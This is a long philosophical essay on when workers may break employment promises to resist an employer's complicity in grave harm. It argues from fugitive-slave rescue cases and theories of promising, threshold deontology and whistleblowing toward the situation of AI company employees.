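# Breaking a contract to resist an employer's part in serious harm, and the case of AI company employees

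## The question and the case it is argued from

People who take a job usually promise to do the work, keep certain things secret and act in the employer's interest. Some later find that the employer is helping to do something gravely wrong, and that they cannot resist it without breaking a promise. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued over when a person in that position may break the agreement. The question now matters in practice to staff at artificial intelligence companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, some of whom object to what their employers sell to governments or fear that the systems they are building could cause a catastrophe.

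Slavery is a good starting point because almost everyone judges such cases without hesitation. Suppose a carter has hired himself out to a merchant for the season. He has promised to drive where the merchant sends him, look after the wagon and keep the merchant's business to himself. He later learns that the merchant makes his money supplying plantations, and that the barrels in the wagon keep a slaveholder's estate running. One night several people from that estate ask him for a ride across the river into a free state. He can take them only by leaving his route, using the wagon for a purpose the merchant would forbid, and lying about where he has been. Similarly, a sailor who has signed on for a whole voyage might let captives ashore, or a clerk who has promised secrecy might warn a family that a buyer is coming for them. In each version of this "escape case", a worker under contract learns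 that his employer profits from slavery, and can free people only by breaking the contract.

### What the law did to rescuers

Under the U.S. *Fugitive Slave Act* of 1850, anyone who knowingly hid a fugitive or helped one escape faced a fine of up to $1,000 and up to six months in prison, and owed the slaveholder another $1,000 in damages for each person lost. A marshal who refused to execute a warrant also faced a $1,000 fine, and Congress commanded "all good citizens" to help with captures when officials called on them. The commissioner who heard a slaveholder's claim could not admit the alleged fugitive's testimony, and he received $10 if he sent the person back but $5 if he did not. The Act refers throughout to persons "owing" service or labor, as if they had defaulted on a debt, though enslaved people had made no such promise. Congress repealed the law on 28 June 1864, according to the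 encyclopedia article *Fugitive Slave Act of 1850*.

An older and milder law, from 1793, produced a case with an unusually full record. In April 1842 John Van Zandt, an Ohio man, was driven north before daylight in a closed wagon on his way home from market in Cincinnati. Eight people were inside with him and a ninth, Andrew, was driving. All nine had been at Wharton Jones's place in Kentucky the evening before. Two men grew suspicious and rode after the wagon. When one of them ordered Andrew to stop, Van Zandt told Andrew to drive over the man. The pursuers caught up and took seven of the nine back to a Kentucky jail. Another of the nine, Jackson, got away but returned within days, and Jones never recovered Andrew. Jones sued Van Zandt for the $500 penalty the law allowed, and a jury awarded it.

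Van Zandt at first told a witness that he had found the group standing by his wagon at three in the morning and did not know how they got there. Later he named the man who had handed them over. He told another witness that he had done right and would do it again. His lawyers, Salmon Chase and William Seward, argued that the law of 1793 was void, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them in *Jones v. Van Zandt* (1847). Justice Levi Woodbury wrote for the court that whether the law may recognise property in human beings was a political question for each state. The judges, he wrote, had also made a promise, and had to stand by the Constitution "with fidelity to their duties and their oaths".

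Van Zandt broke a statute, but unlike the carter, he broke no promise, since he had made none to Jones. Approving of people like him today therefore means approving of lawbreaking. That approval extends to the carter only if a private promise to a man who profits from slavery counts for no more than the statute did. Most people will find this a small further assumption, but the comparison depends on it.

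Weinberg (2002), in *Of Theory and Theodicy*, a study of how judges handle immoral law, called the slavery cases easy and wrote that some questions have "only one decent answer". Another legal scholar had praised an Illinois ruling that let prosecutors try a resident for helping a slave escape, seeing it as a reasonable accommodation to the slave states. Weinberg objected that this result puts loyalty to an immoral law above the duty to rescue its victims. She did not think her moral judgment was a product of hindsight. Judges in both North and South said that slavery was wrong while they enforced it, and a Kentucky court in 1820 described the right to hold slaves as having no foundation in the law of nature.

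Boston in the 1850s supports her on this, because many residents did not condemn the people who rescued fugitive slaves, even though the statute and the courts did. According to Soifer's *Status, Contract, and Promises Unkept* (1987), a crowd cheered in February 1851 as free black Bostonians carried a fugitive named Shadrach out of the courthouse, past Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw, who was trying to bar the door. Two months later Shaw, who was widely known to oppose slavery, stooped under a chain around the same building to go in and order another man's return. After a failed rescue in 1854, prosecutors could not get a Massachusetts jury to convict the people who had attempted it.

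### What a worker promises

Nobody has to make a promise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) points out, but anyone who makes one takes on a moral obligation to the particular person who receives it. By contrast, everyone owes everyone the duty not to harm. In an example from the philosopher David Owens, if you promise me a lift home, I gain the right to require you to drive me.

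Philosophers disagree about why promises bind. According to Scanlon's summary in *Promising* (1998), many appeal to a social practice whose rules people have a duty to follow, because the practice is useful or because fairness requires it. Others think a broken promise directly wrongs the person whose expectations the promisor disappoints. On the first view, other carters may complain about the carter, since merchants will now trust them a little less. On the second, the complaint belongs only to the merchant, who has been living off slavery. On either view, the people in the wagon were not party to the promise, and it is hard to see how the carter's promise to someone else could cancel whatever he owes them.

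A contract is an agreement that courts will enforce. Markovits and Atiq (2021), in *Philosophy of Contract Law*, describe contractual obligations as chosen: when Brody accepts Susan's offer to sell him a canoe, their choices change what each may legally demand of the other. Contracts often involve promises, but either can exist without the other. A researcher who tells a colleague that she will read his draft by Friday has made a promise that no court will enforce. Someone who signs a long standard form unread may be bound by a contract without having promised, in the ordinary sense, to do much of what it requires. A party breaches a contract by failing to do what it requires, whether or not a court would give the other party a remedy.

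Complicity is responsibility for someone else's wrong, incurred by knowingly contributing to it. The carter becomes complicit when he learns what the barrels are for and keeps driving. He could end his complicity by giving notice, but the people at the river would still be slaves. Wanting to avoid complicity therefore gives him a reason to stop working for the merchant. Explaining why he should take anyone across requires a further reason, such as a duty to rescue.

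A pro tanto duty has real weight but can give way to a stronger one. If the carter's promise created a pro tanto duty, he may be right to break the promise and still owe the merchant something afterwards, perhaps an explanation or the cost of the wagon. He owes nothing if the promise created no duty.

An AI researcher typically promises an employer work, confidentiality and loyalty. The promise of confidentiality is usually made through a non-disclosure agreement, a contract not to reveal specified information. Loyalty means at least not acting against the company while being paid by it. Some researchers also sign a non-disparagement agreement, a contract not to criticise the company even on the basis of public facts, though terms vary between companies and over time.

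Loyalty is the hardest of these to define. *OpenAI employees*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong in early 2026, urged staff to stop doing good work after OpenAI made an agreement with the US military that, in its author's view, would help to build automated weapons and mass surveillance. The debate in the comments was largely about what those staff had promised. One commenter held that an employee agrees to work in the company's interests and renews that understanding with colleagues every day. He wrote that every contract has an unwritten clause that neither side is trying to take unfair advantage of the other. Another replied that employees agree only to do certain work for pay, and that people write contracts to avoid relying on unspoken trust. The post's author added that OpenAI's leaders had broken any implicit bargain first, by turning a philanthropic project into a profit-making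 one. That argument, if it works, applies only to people who joined because of the old mission.

### From refusing a task to sabotage

"Breaking the contract" covers acts that have little in common. The table ranks them from mildest to gravest, based more on bad faith than on damage. A leaked document can do a company far more damage than a week of slacking off.

| Act | Escape case | AI company | What it breaks |
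|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a task | The carter openly declines one load | A researcher openly declines one project | The promise to work, as far as that task goes |
| Leaving quietly | He gives notice | She resigns | Nothing, if either side may end the job at will; otherwise a fixed term or notice period |
| Leaving and speaking | He quits and tells the town why | She resigns and publishes her reasons | A non-disparagement agreement, if she signed one; confidentiality only if she reveals secrets |
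| Telling a regulator | He reports the merchant to a magistrate | She reports a danger to an agency | Confidentiality on its face, though the law may excuse it |
| Telling the public | He hands the merchant's papers to a newspaper | She gives internal documents to a journalist | Confidentiality and loyalty |
| Withholding effort in secret | He dawdles and blames the horses | She lets faults pass and pretends to be busy | The promise to work, and honesty towards colleagues |
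| Sabotage | He wrecks the wagon | She damages code or equipment | Work and loyalty, and duties that no contract created |

Conscientious refusal is openly declining a task because one believes it is wrong. Whistleblowing is an insider's disclosure of wrongdoing or danger, against the organisation's wishes, to someone able to act on it, such as a regulator or the public. Leaving a job breaks a promise only in some cases. The sailor who signed on for the voyage breaches his contract if he leaves at the next port, but many AI researchers can quit without breaching theirs. A commenter on another forum post, *Do you work at an AI lab?*, told readers that they could quit at any time, whatever their contracts said. This is forum advice, not legal authority, but it is consistent with at-will employment. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) is a recent example of leaving and speaking out. Its author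 learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies within the US Department of Homeland Security, pressed the company from inside, then left and published an account.

Some of the sharpest exchanges under the LessWrong post were about the line between withholding effort and sabotage. One commenter defended work-to-rule, a protest in which workers do exactly what their contract requires and nothing more, because a worker can do it without lying. He thought it was probably justified if the employer is evil, but saw hiding backdoors in code or scheming to get competent colleagues fired as different. Work-to-rule breaks no contract, but the post went further and suggested that employees pretend to review code. Several readers objected to the pretence more than to the lost work.

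Philosophers who write about breaking the law for a cause also disagree about secrecy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* reports that John Rawls and Hugo Bedau thought civil disobedience must be open, with advance warning to the authorities. Critics answer that a warning often lets the authorities prevent the act. Some of them accept covert action if the person takes responsibility later, as Van Zandt did after driving in the dark and Edward Snowden did after leaking documents on mass surveillance by the US government. Others call covert acts uncivil but leave open whether they are justified.

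The escape case belongs near the bottom of the table. The carter takes his employer's wagon, deceives him and works directly against the trade he lives by, while still drawing his wages. People approve of what he does even though the breach is not mild, so their approval must come from the circumstances.

### What makes the escape case easy

Five features do most of the work, and the record of Van Zandt's journey shows each of them.

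The harm in Van Zandt's case was certain. He told one of his pursuers that he knew his passengers were slaves, but that they were born free.

The victims are identifiable. Andrew was about thirty years old; a witness priced his labour at $600.

The wrong is already under way, so the carter is not acting on a forecast of what the merchant may do. Waiting for better evidence would only lengthen the captivity.

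Fugitives had no lawful remedy. Massachusetts courts freed some people whose owners had voluntarily brought them into the state, including a six-year-old girl named Med in 1836, but the ruling in her case did not cover fugitives. Under the 1850 law, a fugitive could not testify, and no other court could interfere once a commissioner had signed the certificate of removal. So a carter who went to the authorities would have been turning his passengers in.

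Finally, the act directly frees someone if it succeeds. It can fail, as it did for most of the nine people who had fled from Jones. "If you had let me alone, the negroes would have been free," Van Zandt told a man who had taken them back. But the driver only has to carry people a few miles for the breach to achieve its aim. Delaying a merchant's deliveries in the hope of weakening slavery in general would be much less likely to work.

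The verdict becomes less certain as each of these features is removed. A carter who only suspects the merchant, or who could free the same people by going to a magistrate, has a weaker excuse for lying to his employer. An AI researcher who fears a future catastrophe may lack several of these features, so the comparison with slavery cannot settle her case unless we know which features the verdict depends on.

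That depends in turn on why the carter may break his word, and there are four main positions. The first is that his promise never bound him, because nobody can acquire a right to another person's help in a grave wrong. Some judges applied this idea to contracts for the sale of slaves. Threshold deontologists, who believe that moral rules hold whatever the consequences until the harm of keeping them passes some level, say that the promise did bind him but that slavery is far past that level. Defenders of keeping one's word reply that a worker who objects must either honour the agreement or openly give it up by leaving, and may not stay on and work against the employer. Some writers on whistleblowing argue that an insider who knows of a serious wrong or danger may have a duty to speak, and would then need an excuse for staying silent.

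## The view that a promise to serve a wrong never binds

The simplest defence of the carter is that he has no promise to break, because the merchant never acquired a right to his help. If so, he does not have to show that freeing people matters more than keeping his word, and he owes the merchant no apology. Philosophers call a promise to do something seriously wrong a wicked promise, and they disagree about whether such a promise creates any obligation.

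### The argument from evasion

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick gave the standard argument for this view in *The Methods of Ethics*. He thought most reflective people would accept that a promise to do wrong is an exception to the rule that promises bind. Suppose you have a duty not to hand a free person to a slave trader, and you then promise a trader that you will. If the promise overrode the duty, anybody could escape any duty by promising someone to violate it, which Sidgwick called clearly absurd. The earlier duty must therefore prevail, much as the law treats a contract to do something illegal as invalid.

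Sidgwick applied the same reasoning to promises not to act, but saw a difficulty, because a promise can sometimes make it right not to do what would otherwise have been a duty. In his example, a man who has promised all his spare money to an undeserving friend must not then give it to a deserving hospital, even if he ought to have preferred the hospital before he promised. Sidgwick was less sure whether a promise to help a friend could take priority over giving one's own children a good education. He admitted that the line between duties a promise can override and those it can't is obscure in practice.

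*Promising to Do Wrong* gives a numerical example of a mild case of this kind. Baker can send funds to a history department, which is worth 10, or to a classics department, which is worth 8 and would benefit her cousin. Suppose a promise adds 5 to the option that keeps it and takes 5 from the option that breaks it. Once Baker has promised the money to classics, classics scores 13 and history scores 5, so her own promise has created a duty to favour her cousin. The paper treats this as a separate puzzle from wicked promises, since Baker's choice is merely second best. A promise of this weight can change which department Baker should fund, but it would make no difference to a choice between a merchant's delivery schedule and several people's freedom.

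Much of the carter's promise was to refrain from acting. He promised not to leave the route, lend out the wagon, or talk. If helping the people at the river is a strict duty, like the duty not to sell them, his promise could not remove it. If helping is closer to charity, the hospital example suggests that a promise might remove the duty. So the argument needs a separate reason to think that he must help, and the evasion point does not supply one.

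Sidgwick's argument also has a gap. The absurdity arises only if the promise cancels the earlier duty. If the promise instead leaves that duty in place and adds a weaker, opposing obligation, nobody escapes the duty by promising, and the trader still has a complaint, though a poor one, when you let him down. Sidgwick's reasoning therefore proves that you must not hand the person over, but not that your promise created no obligation.

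### Whether a wicked promise leaves anything behind

David Owens (2016), in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, defends the second possibility. He gives three signs that a person is under an obligation: it makes sense to do the thing simply because one is obliged to, it makes sense to ignore some of the reasons against it, such as one's own convenience, and guilt is a fitting response to not doing it. He finds all three in a man who has promised to drive the getaway car for a bank robbery. The man might turn up purely because he gave his word, and he might refuse to let the danger to himself count. If he stays at home, he may well feel that he has let his accomplices down, even though staying at home was right. Owens borrows from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart the idea that someone can have an obligation to do something he ought not to do. Liberman similarly holds that the driver's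 promise was still a promise, although it was wrong to make.

Owens's main opponents think that a promise gives away part of the promisor's own freedom. On this view, nobody can promise away the freedom to rob a bank, because nobody has it. Hugo Grotius argued along these lines in 1625. By Owens's account, J. Altham's essay *Wicked Promises* (1985) reaches the same conclusion by assuming that a wicked order does not bind its recipient and suggesting that a wicked promise is no different. Owens doubts the assumption, because an army could not function if every order that a soldier reasonably thought wrong were void. A soldier with qualms about commandeering a private car might sensibly obey anyway, though one told to kill a large number of civilians could not treat the wrongness of the order as someone else's concern. A company is similar, since employees constantly follow instructions that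 they would not have given.

Seana Shiffrin (2011) holds that immoral promises are invalid. She then has to explain why a robber who breaks one seems to have behaved badly towards his accomplices. According to Owens, she answers that the robber misrepresented himself when he promised, because he claimed to take on an obligation that nobody can take on. Owens replies by imagining that the accomplices notice the robber losing his nerve and release him from his promise before the robbery. He has still misrepresented himself, but he has surely avoided doing something worse, and it is hard to say what that worse thing would have been unless the promise bound him.

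A defender of Shiffrin can answer that the driver avoided leaving armed people outside a bank with no car, which is a shabby thing to do to anyone who is counting on you, even without a promise. Owens thinks that guilt can be fitting even when the breach has no bad effects, but that is a claim about how a decent person would feel, and not everyone will share the feeling.

Owens's other objection is more serious, because it concerns which promises fail to bind. Most of his opponents accept that a person who promises to be in two places at once has two genuine obligations, even though he must wrong someone whatever he does. They therefore cannot say that a promise fails whenever keeping it would wrong somebody. Saying that it fails when the act is wrong in itself would not rule out a promise to help rob a bank, because emptying a vault is not wrong in itself, and security firms do it every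 day. Judith Jarvis Thomson suggested that a promise fails if the person who receives it was at fault in accepting it. A terrorist who accepts a helper's promise is at fault because he knows what it will involve. But if a friend accepts the promise of a book without knowing that it belongs to a third person, Thomson thought the promise still binds, even if the only way to keep it is to steal. Owens answers that a promise can be valid even when the recipient knows that someone will suffer by it. If C has promised a book to B, and A needs it more, A may persuade C to promise it to A instead, and leave C to deal with letting B down.

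The legal scholar F. E. Guerra-Pujol (2016) took the opposite view in *Immoral Promises*. His example is from the television series *Breaking Bad*, in which Walter White and his former student Jesse agree to manufacture methamphetamine and split the profits. Guerra-Pujol examines three theories of why promises bind, based on the consequences of keeping them, the promisor's intention to bind himself, and the expectations of the person who receives the promise. None of them depends on what was promised, so any of the three could oblige Jesse to help make the drug. Guerra-Pujol considers this a flaw in the theories and insists that an inherently immoral promise "does not and cannot" create an obligation.

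He supports that claim mostly by saying that few people would deny it. By the end, he doubts that there is a satisfying way to weigh keeping promises against avoiding harm, and suggests only that promises might come second. But the two would not need to be weighed if the promise created no obligation.

This dispute affects only what the carter owes the merchant afterwards, since nobody in it thinks he should help to keep people in slavery. Owens believes that even a justified breach wrongs the other party, who may be due an explanation or an apology. It is hard to accept that the carter should ask the merchant's forgiveness for taking people across the river. But Owens leaves room for an exception. He writes that some acts may be so abhorrent that there is no value in being able to bind anyone to do them, and slavery is as good a candidate as any. So he could agree that a promise to deliver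 captives does not bind, while denying that this is true of every wicked promise.

### Two lawsuits over the price of slaves

The highest court of Massachusetts decided a version of this question in 1810, in *Greenwood v. Curtis*. The plaintiff, a merchant in Charleston, South Carolina, sent a ship called the *Hope* to the coast of Africa in 1802. Benjamin Curtis, who ran trading posts on the Rio Pongos, took the whole cargo on credit and agreed to pay for it with 115 slaves. He delivered 59. In July he signed an account that put the remaining balance at 6,056 bars, a local currency, equal to $4,481.41. On the same day he signed a note promising to settle nearly all of that balance with nine "four-foot slaves" and thirty-seven "prime slaves". When the merchant's agent came to collect, Curtis refused. The merchant sued him in Massachusetts, which had banned its own citizens from the slave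 trade in 1787.

Chief Justice Parsons said that Massachusetts would normally enforce a contract that was lawful where the parties made it, but not one founded on "moral turpitude". He accepted that this might rule out the note, so he gave judgment on the account instead. The merchant had sold ordinary goods and Curtis had acknowledged a debt in money, and Parsons saw nothing immoral in selling goods or paying for them. He also thought it would be dishonest for Curtis to keep what he owed.

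Judge Sedgwick disagreed. He had left to hold court elsewhere before Parsons delivered the opinion, so the court's reporter printed his argument in a footnote. He thought Parsons had treated one bargain as two. The parties had agreed that the account and the note were parts of the same transaction, and the debt existed only because Curtis had promised to deliver people and failed to. By Parsons's logic, Sedgwick wrote, a man who had paid an assassin to murder his father could sue for his money back if the assassin did not do it. He added that Curtis would have had to seize people living free in their own country, and that they would have had a right to resist him, even by killing him.

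Sixty years later Judge Caldwell, of the federal Circuit Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, relied on that footnote in *Osborn v. Nicholson* (1870). In March 1861 Henry Osborn sold a man named Albert, about twenty-three years old, to Young Nicholson for $1,300 on credit, with a written warranty that Albert was "a slave for life". According to the defence, the US government freed Albert on 1 January 1862. Osborn sued for the price in 1869, and Caldwell ruled for Nicholson.

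Caldwell reasoned that slavery was contrary to natural right, so only the laws of the slave states had ever supported a contract for a slave. The Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, had ended those laws and, with them, Osborn's remedy. He also found an implied condition in every such contract that the state might one day dissolve the right it had given. He added that if Nicholson defended himself by claiming that Albert had been unsound in body or mind, the court would have to work out the market value of a free citizen, who might be serving on a jury or even as a judge.

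The U.S. Supreme Court reversed him in *Osborn v. Nicholson*, at its December 1871 term. Justice Swayne wrote that the contract was valid when the parties made it, that Osborn's right to the money had become complete, and that nothing in the Thirteenth Amendment took it away. He compared emancipation to the state taking land for a railway, where the loss falls on whoever owns the property at the time. Nicholson could have asked for a guarantee against emancipation but had not, and Swayne wrote that the Court's duty was "not to make contracts for the parties."

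Chief Justice Salmon Chase, who had once been Van Zandt's lawyer, dissented. He said that contracts for slaves were against sound morals and lost their force when the laws supporting them ended. He thought only this principle could justify the Fourteenth Amendment's ban on compensating slaveholders for the people they had lost.

Swayne called the slave trade an "atrocious traffic" and enforced the contract anyway. These judges disagreed about how far the wrong in one promise affects the promises connected to it. None of them ordered anyone to hand over a person. The majorities enforced a debt of money, while Sedgwick, Caldwell and Chase thought the money was too closely tied to the people sold. Even Caldwell allowed that a court could enforce a slave contract while the slave laws stood, so he is a poor authority for the view that such a contract never binds, and Sedgwick is a better one.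 The captives also had nothing to gain from the result. A ruling against the sellers would have given a windfall to someone else in the trade, whereas the carter's breach benefits the people in the wagon.

### Innocent promises that come to shield a wrong

The carter's promises resemble the debt of money more than the promise to deliver slaves. He made them before he knew where the merchant's income came from. Driving a wagon is not wrong, and neither is keeping a merchant's business private. Sidgwick's argument applies to one part of what the carter promised, delivering the barrels. The carter now knows that delivering them helps to hold people captive, and his promise cannot make that right.

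This view is harder to apply to promises of silence. A researcher signs a non-disclosure agreement in her first week at an AI company, promising to protect its designs and its customers' data. Two years later, the agreement also covers a test result suggesting that the product is dangerous. She never promised to do wrong, and the company may not have been asking her to.

Owens mentions a small case of this sort. A philosophy department ought to know that it has very little chance of getting a new post, but you have promised the chair, who wants to keep morale up, not to tell anyone. He leaves open whether you are bound. Under Thomson's test, most such promises would still bind, because someone who asks for discretion before anything has gone wrong is not at fault for asking. Her case of the borrowed book is close to the researcher's. The promise was innocent but turns out to require a wrong,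 and on her account it still binds. The reason you should not steal the book is that it belongs to someone else, not that the promise is defective.

One way around this is to say that the promise of silence never covered such a case. Sidgwick considered a broad version of this idea, that every promise binds only while the important circumstances stay much the same. He objected that this makes the duty to keep promises far less definite. He was right, because almost anyone who regrets a promise can point to something that has changed.

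A narrower condition is more plausible: a promise of silence does not cover serious wrongdoing by the person who asked for it. Suppose the merchant had been required, when hiring the carter, to ask him explicitly to keep quiet even if the business turned out to depend on slavery. Many carters would have refused the job, and the merchant might not have dared to ask. The merchant can hardly claim that the carter agreed to this implicitly if he himself could not have asked for it openly.

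Swayne's reply to Nicholson also applies to workers. A worker who wanted an exception could have bargained for one, and nobody else should add it to the contract afterwards. This reply is reasonable against a slave buyer who agreed a price with another trader, but it is weaker against an employee who signed a standard form on her first day and could not change its terms.

The implied condition doesn't help when the promise was about the wrong from the beginning. The Christian Century's *Made to be broken* describes a girl who tells two friends that her father is sexually abusing her, and makes them promise not to tell anyone because she is afraid of what he would do. No unspoken exception can release them, since the abuse is what they agreed to keep secret. The magazine advises comparing the harm of breaking the promise with the harm of keeping it. That is sensible, but following it means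 dropping the claim that the promise never bound them.

The friends would also be trying to protect the girl herself, against her own judgment. Sidgwick discussed promises that would injure the person who received them. He thought nobody should hand over poison because the recipient insists that it is wholesome food, but he could not say at what point, in less extreme cases, one should defer to the recipient's judgment. An AI researcher may face the same difficulty if she believes that her employer's work endangers everyone, including its executives. They would tell her that she is mistaken and that she made the promise to them.

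Even where the condition applies, it does not release the worker from much. The carter may tell a magistrate what the barrels are for, but he may not publish the merchant's unrelated debts, and an exception to his promise of silence does not permit him to take the wagon. Legislatures have written some exceptions of this kind into modern employment law, but the moral case for them does not depend on the law.

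### Who broke faith first

The argument from forfeiture accepts that the promise was valid when the worker made it, but holds that the employer lost the right to insist on it by breaking faith first. The post *OpenAI employees* argued that the company's leaders had broken any implicit bargain with staff by abandoning its philanthropic mission. It added that such a bargain would also cover the work people had already done for the company under false pretences. A later comment in the thread said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and his backers had broken the company's charter, its mission and a board with pro-humanity goals, so he deserved the same in return.

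The comment compared the situation to an iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gains in any single round by defecting, but both do better in the long run if they cooperate. Someone who keeps cooperating with a player who always defects will keep losing, so retaliating can be the better choice.

Another commenter replied that in the "trembling-hand" version of the game, where players sometimes defect by accident, the other side always seems to be betraying you. Two players who both retaliate can fall into a feud that neither meant to start, and each will remember the other as having started it. The commenter argued that people, including the author, are bad at judging who defected first.

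This is a warning about evidence, and it does not prove that OpenAI's leaders kept faith with their staff. Anyone can check whether a company has changed its legal structure, but it is harder to establish that the change betrayed the staff, since the leaders could say that the mission needed the money. An employee who decides the question alone also has a motive to find betrayal, because that would permit her to do what she may already have wanted to do. One critic of the post granted that the forfeiture argument was a legitimate point, but said that anyone proposing sabotage should first list the underhanded acts that justified it.

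Another commenter tried to defend resistance without appealing to forfeiture. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and it doesn't require staff to defer to Altman. An employee who resists him might therefore be keeping her promise. Sidgwick's account of promising counts against this argument. He held that someone who makes a promise normally commits to particular means, not to the other party's larger end. So a programmer who has promised to write code can't keep that promise by writing bad code, even if she does it to serve the mission.

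Forfeiture also releases a worker only from what she owed to the party that broke faith. Even if OpenAI's leaders betrayed their staff, her colleagues did not, so she would need some other excuse for lying to them about whether she had checked their code. Doing damage in return also goes further than no longer keeping her half of a broken bargain, and the only reason the comment about Altman gives for doing damage is that he deserves it.

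The escape case does not depend on the merchant betraying the carter. Even if the merchant had paid him on time all season and answered honestly when asked about his customers, the people at the river would still be enslaved.

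## The view that a promise binds until the harm is grave enough

Many people who approve of the carter would say that his promise gave the merchant a real claim on him, but that he was right to break it because the people at the river had a stronger claim, with far more at stake. It is hard to say how much stronger the other claim has to be.

### A promise against a rescue

The classic account is in *The Right and the Good* (1930), by the British philosopher W. D. Ross. He thought that someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose should break the appointment if he could prevent a serious accident by doing so. In Ross's view, the person has a duty to keep his promise and a duty to relieve distress, and in these circumstances the duty to relieve distress is weightier. Utilitarians say instead that he should break the promise because preventing the accident does more good,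 but Ross thought this misdescribed how people reason. He called such duties prima facie duties, and apologised for the phrase because it suggests that the duties may turn out to be illusory. Philosophers now often call them pro tanto duties.

Ross's list of duties includes keeping promises, repairing the wrongs one has done, returning favours, justice, doing good and not injuring others. The merchant can appeal mainly to the carter's promise. But the carter can relieve the distress of the people at the river, who have done nothing to deserve their captivity. He may also have a wrong to repair, because his deliveries helped to keep the estate running. Ross thought that people who have taken part in an unjust economic system, and assented to it, have an extra reason to put its injustices right. That applies to any load the carter hauled after he learned what it was for, and less clearly to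 earlier loads. An engineer who has knowingly built part of a harmful product likewise has a reason to act that an outsider lacks.

Ross gave no formula for comparing these duties. He held that promises weigh a great deal, and that beyond this a person must study the situation and form a judgement, much as a reader judges the beauty of a poem without adding up its good and bad lines. People can be certain that promises count, but never that breaking a particular promise is right, so whoever decides takes "a moral risk". This gives little help to two people who agree on every fact about the merchant and still disagree about the carter. Ross answered that utilitarians are no better off, because when they choose between producing knowledge and producing pleasure, they too can only offer an opinion about which is worth more.

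### Why the effects of a promise are not enough

A plain consequentialist holds that the right act is whichever has the best results, so a promise matters only through its effects. Ross imagined a case in which keeping a promise to A would do A 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would do 1,001 units of good for B, to whom you have promised nothing. If everything else is equal, the consequentialist must break the promise for one extra unit of good. Ross thought only a much greater difference could justify breaking it. He thought this was true even if A himself would receive the 1,001 units, since A has a claim to the particular thing you promised him.

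Utilitarians reply that everything else is never equal, because keeping promises strengthens the general confidence on which commerce depends and breaking them weakens it. If keeping this promise adds x units of good and breaking it does y units of harm, the comparison is between 1,000 + x and 1,001 − y, and the promise should be kept. Ross answered that the problem remains, because a utilitarian must still break the promise if the alternative offers even slightly more than 1,000 + x + y. He also imagined two men dying alone together, one of whom has made the other a promise. Breaking it would not affect anybody's confidence in promises, but it is hard to believe that the promise has therefore lapsed.

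This matters for workers because many of their breaches are secret. If the merchant never finds out where his wagon went, nobody will trust carters any less, so a consequentialist doesn't have to count a loss of trust against the breach. A researcher who quietly lets faults pass could make the same argument about her employer's trust in her. On Ross's account the argument fails, because she made the promise to a particular employer, who has a claim on her whether or not the employer discovers the breach.

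### The rule as an inequality

Threshold deontologists set a level of harm at which a moral rule no longer binds, in an attempt to say more than that one must use judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* contrasts them with absolutists such as Kant, who endorsed the saying that justice should be done even if the world perishes.

The legal philosopher Michael Moore took the threshold position in *Torture and the Balance of Evils* (1989), an article about an Israeli commission that had largely defended how the country's security service interrogated terrorist suspects. Larry Alexander's *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) summarises Moore's view as being that nobody may torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but that it becomes permissible, and perhaps obligatory, when enough lives are at stake.

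Zamir and Medina, in *Law, Economics, and Morality*, proposed using mathematical functions to decide when an act may override a moral constraint. A very simple one is enough for the carter. He may break his promise only if

p × H − C > T

H is the harm that the breach would prevent if it worked, and p is the chance that it works. C is the harm that the breach does, including the merchant's loss and any damage to trust. T is the threshold. A plain consequentialist sets T at zero because he thinks any net gain is enough, and he would add that the carter must break the promise whenever there is one. A threshold deontologist sets T higher.

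Suppose freeing one person prevents 100 units of harm, using the wagon does 5, and T is 50. These figures are invented, and only their proportions matter.

| What the breach offers | p × H | Minus C | Plain consequentialist (T = 0) | Threshold view (T = 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person freed for certain | 100 | 95 | Must break it | May break it |
| Ten people freed for certain | 1,000 | 995 | Must break it | May break it |
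| A 10 per cent chance of freeing one | 10 | 5 | Must break it | Must keep it |

With these figures, the two views conflict about freeing one person when the chance of success is between 5 and 55 per cent. Under both views, the carter must keep his promise if the chance is lower and may break it if the chance is higher.

Many readers will feel that the carter should try even with a 10 per cent chance of success. If so, they think T is much lower than 50. A T of 50 would make a season's haulage contract worth half of what slavery takes from a person. If T is 2, the threshold view could require at most a 7 per cent chance, and the dispute almost disappears. The two views then differ mainly on breaches that do little good, such as dawdling on deliveries.

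The consequentialist's answer at 10 per cent also depends on how much harm a failed attempt would do. Slaveholders punished people who ran away, so failure could leave the passenger worse off. If recapture would add 10 units of harm, a 90 per cent chance of it means an expected loss of 9, and the net result falls from 5 to −4. The passenger might still want to go, since the expected gain of 10 exceeds that loss. The net result is negative only because it also counts the 5 units of harm to the merchant and to trust in carters. Few people would let a merchant's late deliveries decide whether a captive may take that chance, which suggests that some of the merchant's losses should not count at full value.

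Not every deontologist would multiply harm by probability like this, either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deontologists have only recently begun to ask what to do when it is uncertain whether an act will violate a duty. One of its examples is taking a scenic drive that slightly raises the chance of missing a lunch you have promised to attend. The carter, by contrast, knows that he will break his promise and doubts only whether it will help. The argument for breaking a promise depends much more on the multiplication when there is a tiny chance of averting an enormous harm, as in arguments about AI catastrophe.

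### Where the threshold comes from

Alexander objects that any threshold is arbitrary. If torture becomes permissible when it would save a thousand lives, why isn't the threshold nine hundred, or two thousand? He thinks deontologists add thresholds only to escape cases that would otherwise refute their theory.

Moore replied in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), a chapter in a collection on Alexander's work edited by Heidi Hurd. He argues that the most stringent obligation prevails on both sides of the threshold. The duty not to torture is more stringent than the duty to produce a small gain, but less stringent than the duty to produce a large one. If that is right, the threshold is the point at which the two duties are equally stringent, and nobody has added it to rescue the theory.

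This explains why there should be a threshold, but not where the carter's threshold lies. Moore accepts that stringency needs an independent definition, since it would be circular to call an obligation more stringent because it prevails. But a threshold can exist even if nobody can locate it. Ross thought that good comes in definite amounts even though nobody can measure them exactly. When people need a number, they can pick a reasonable one while admitting that a nearby one would also have worked, as legislators have done in AI statutes that define catastrophic risk.

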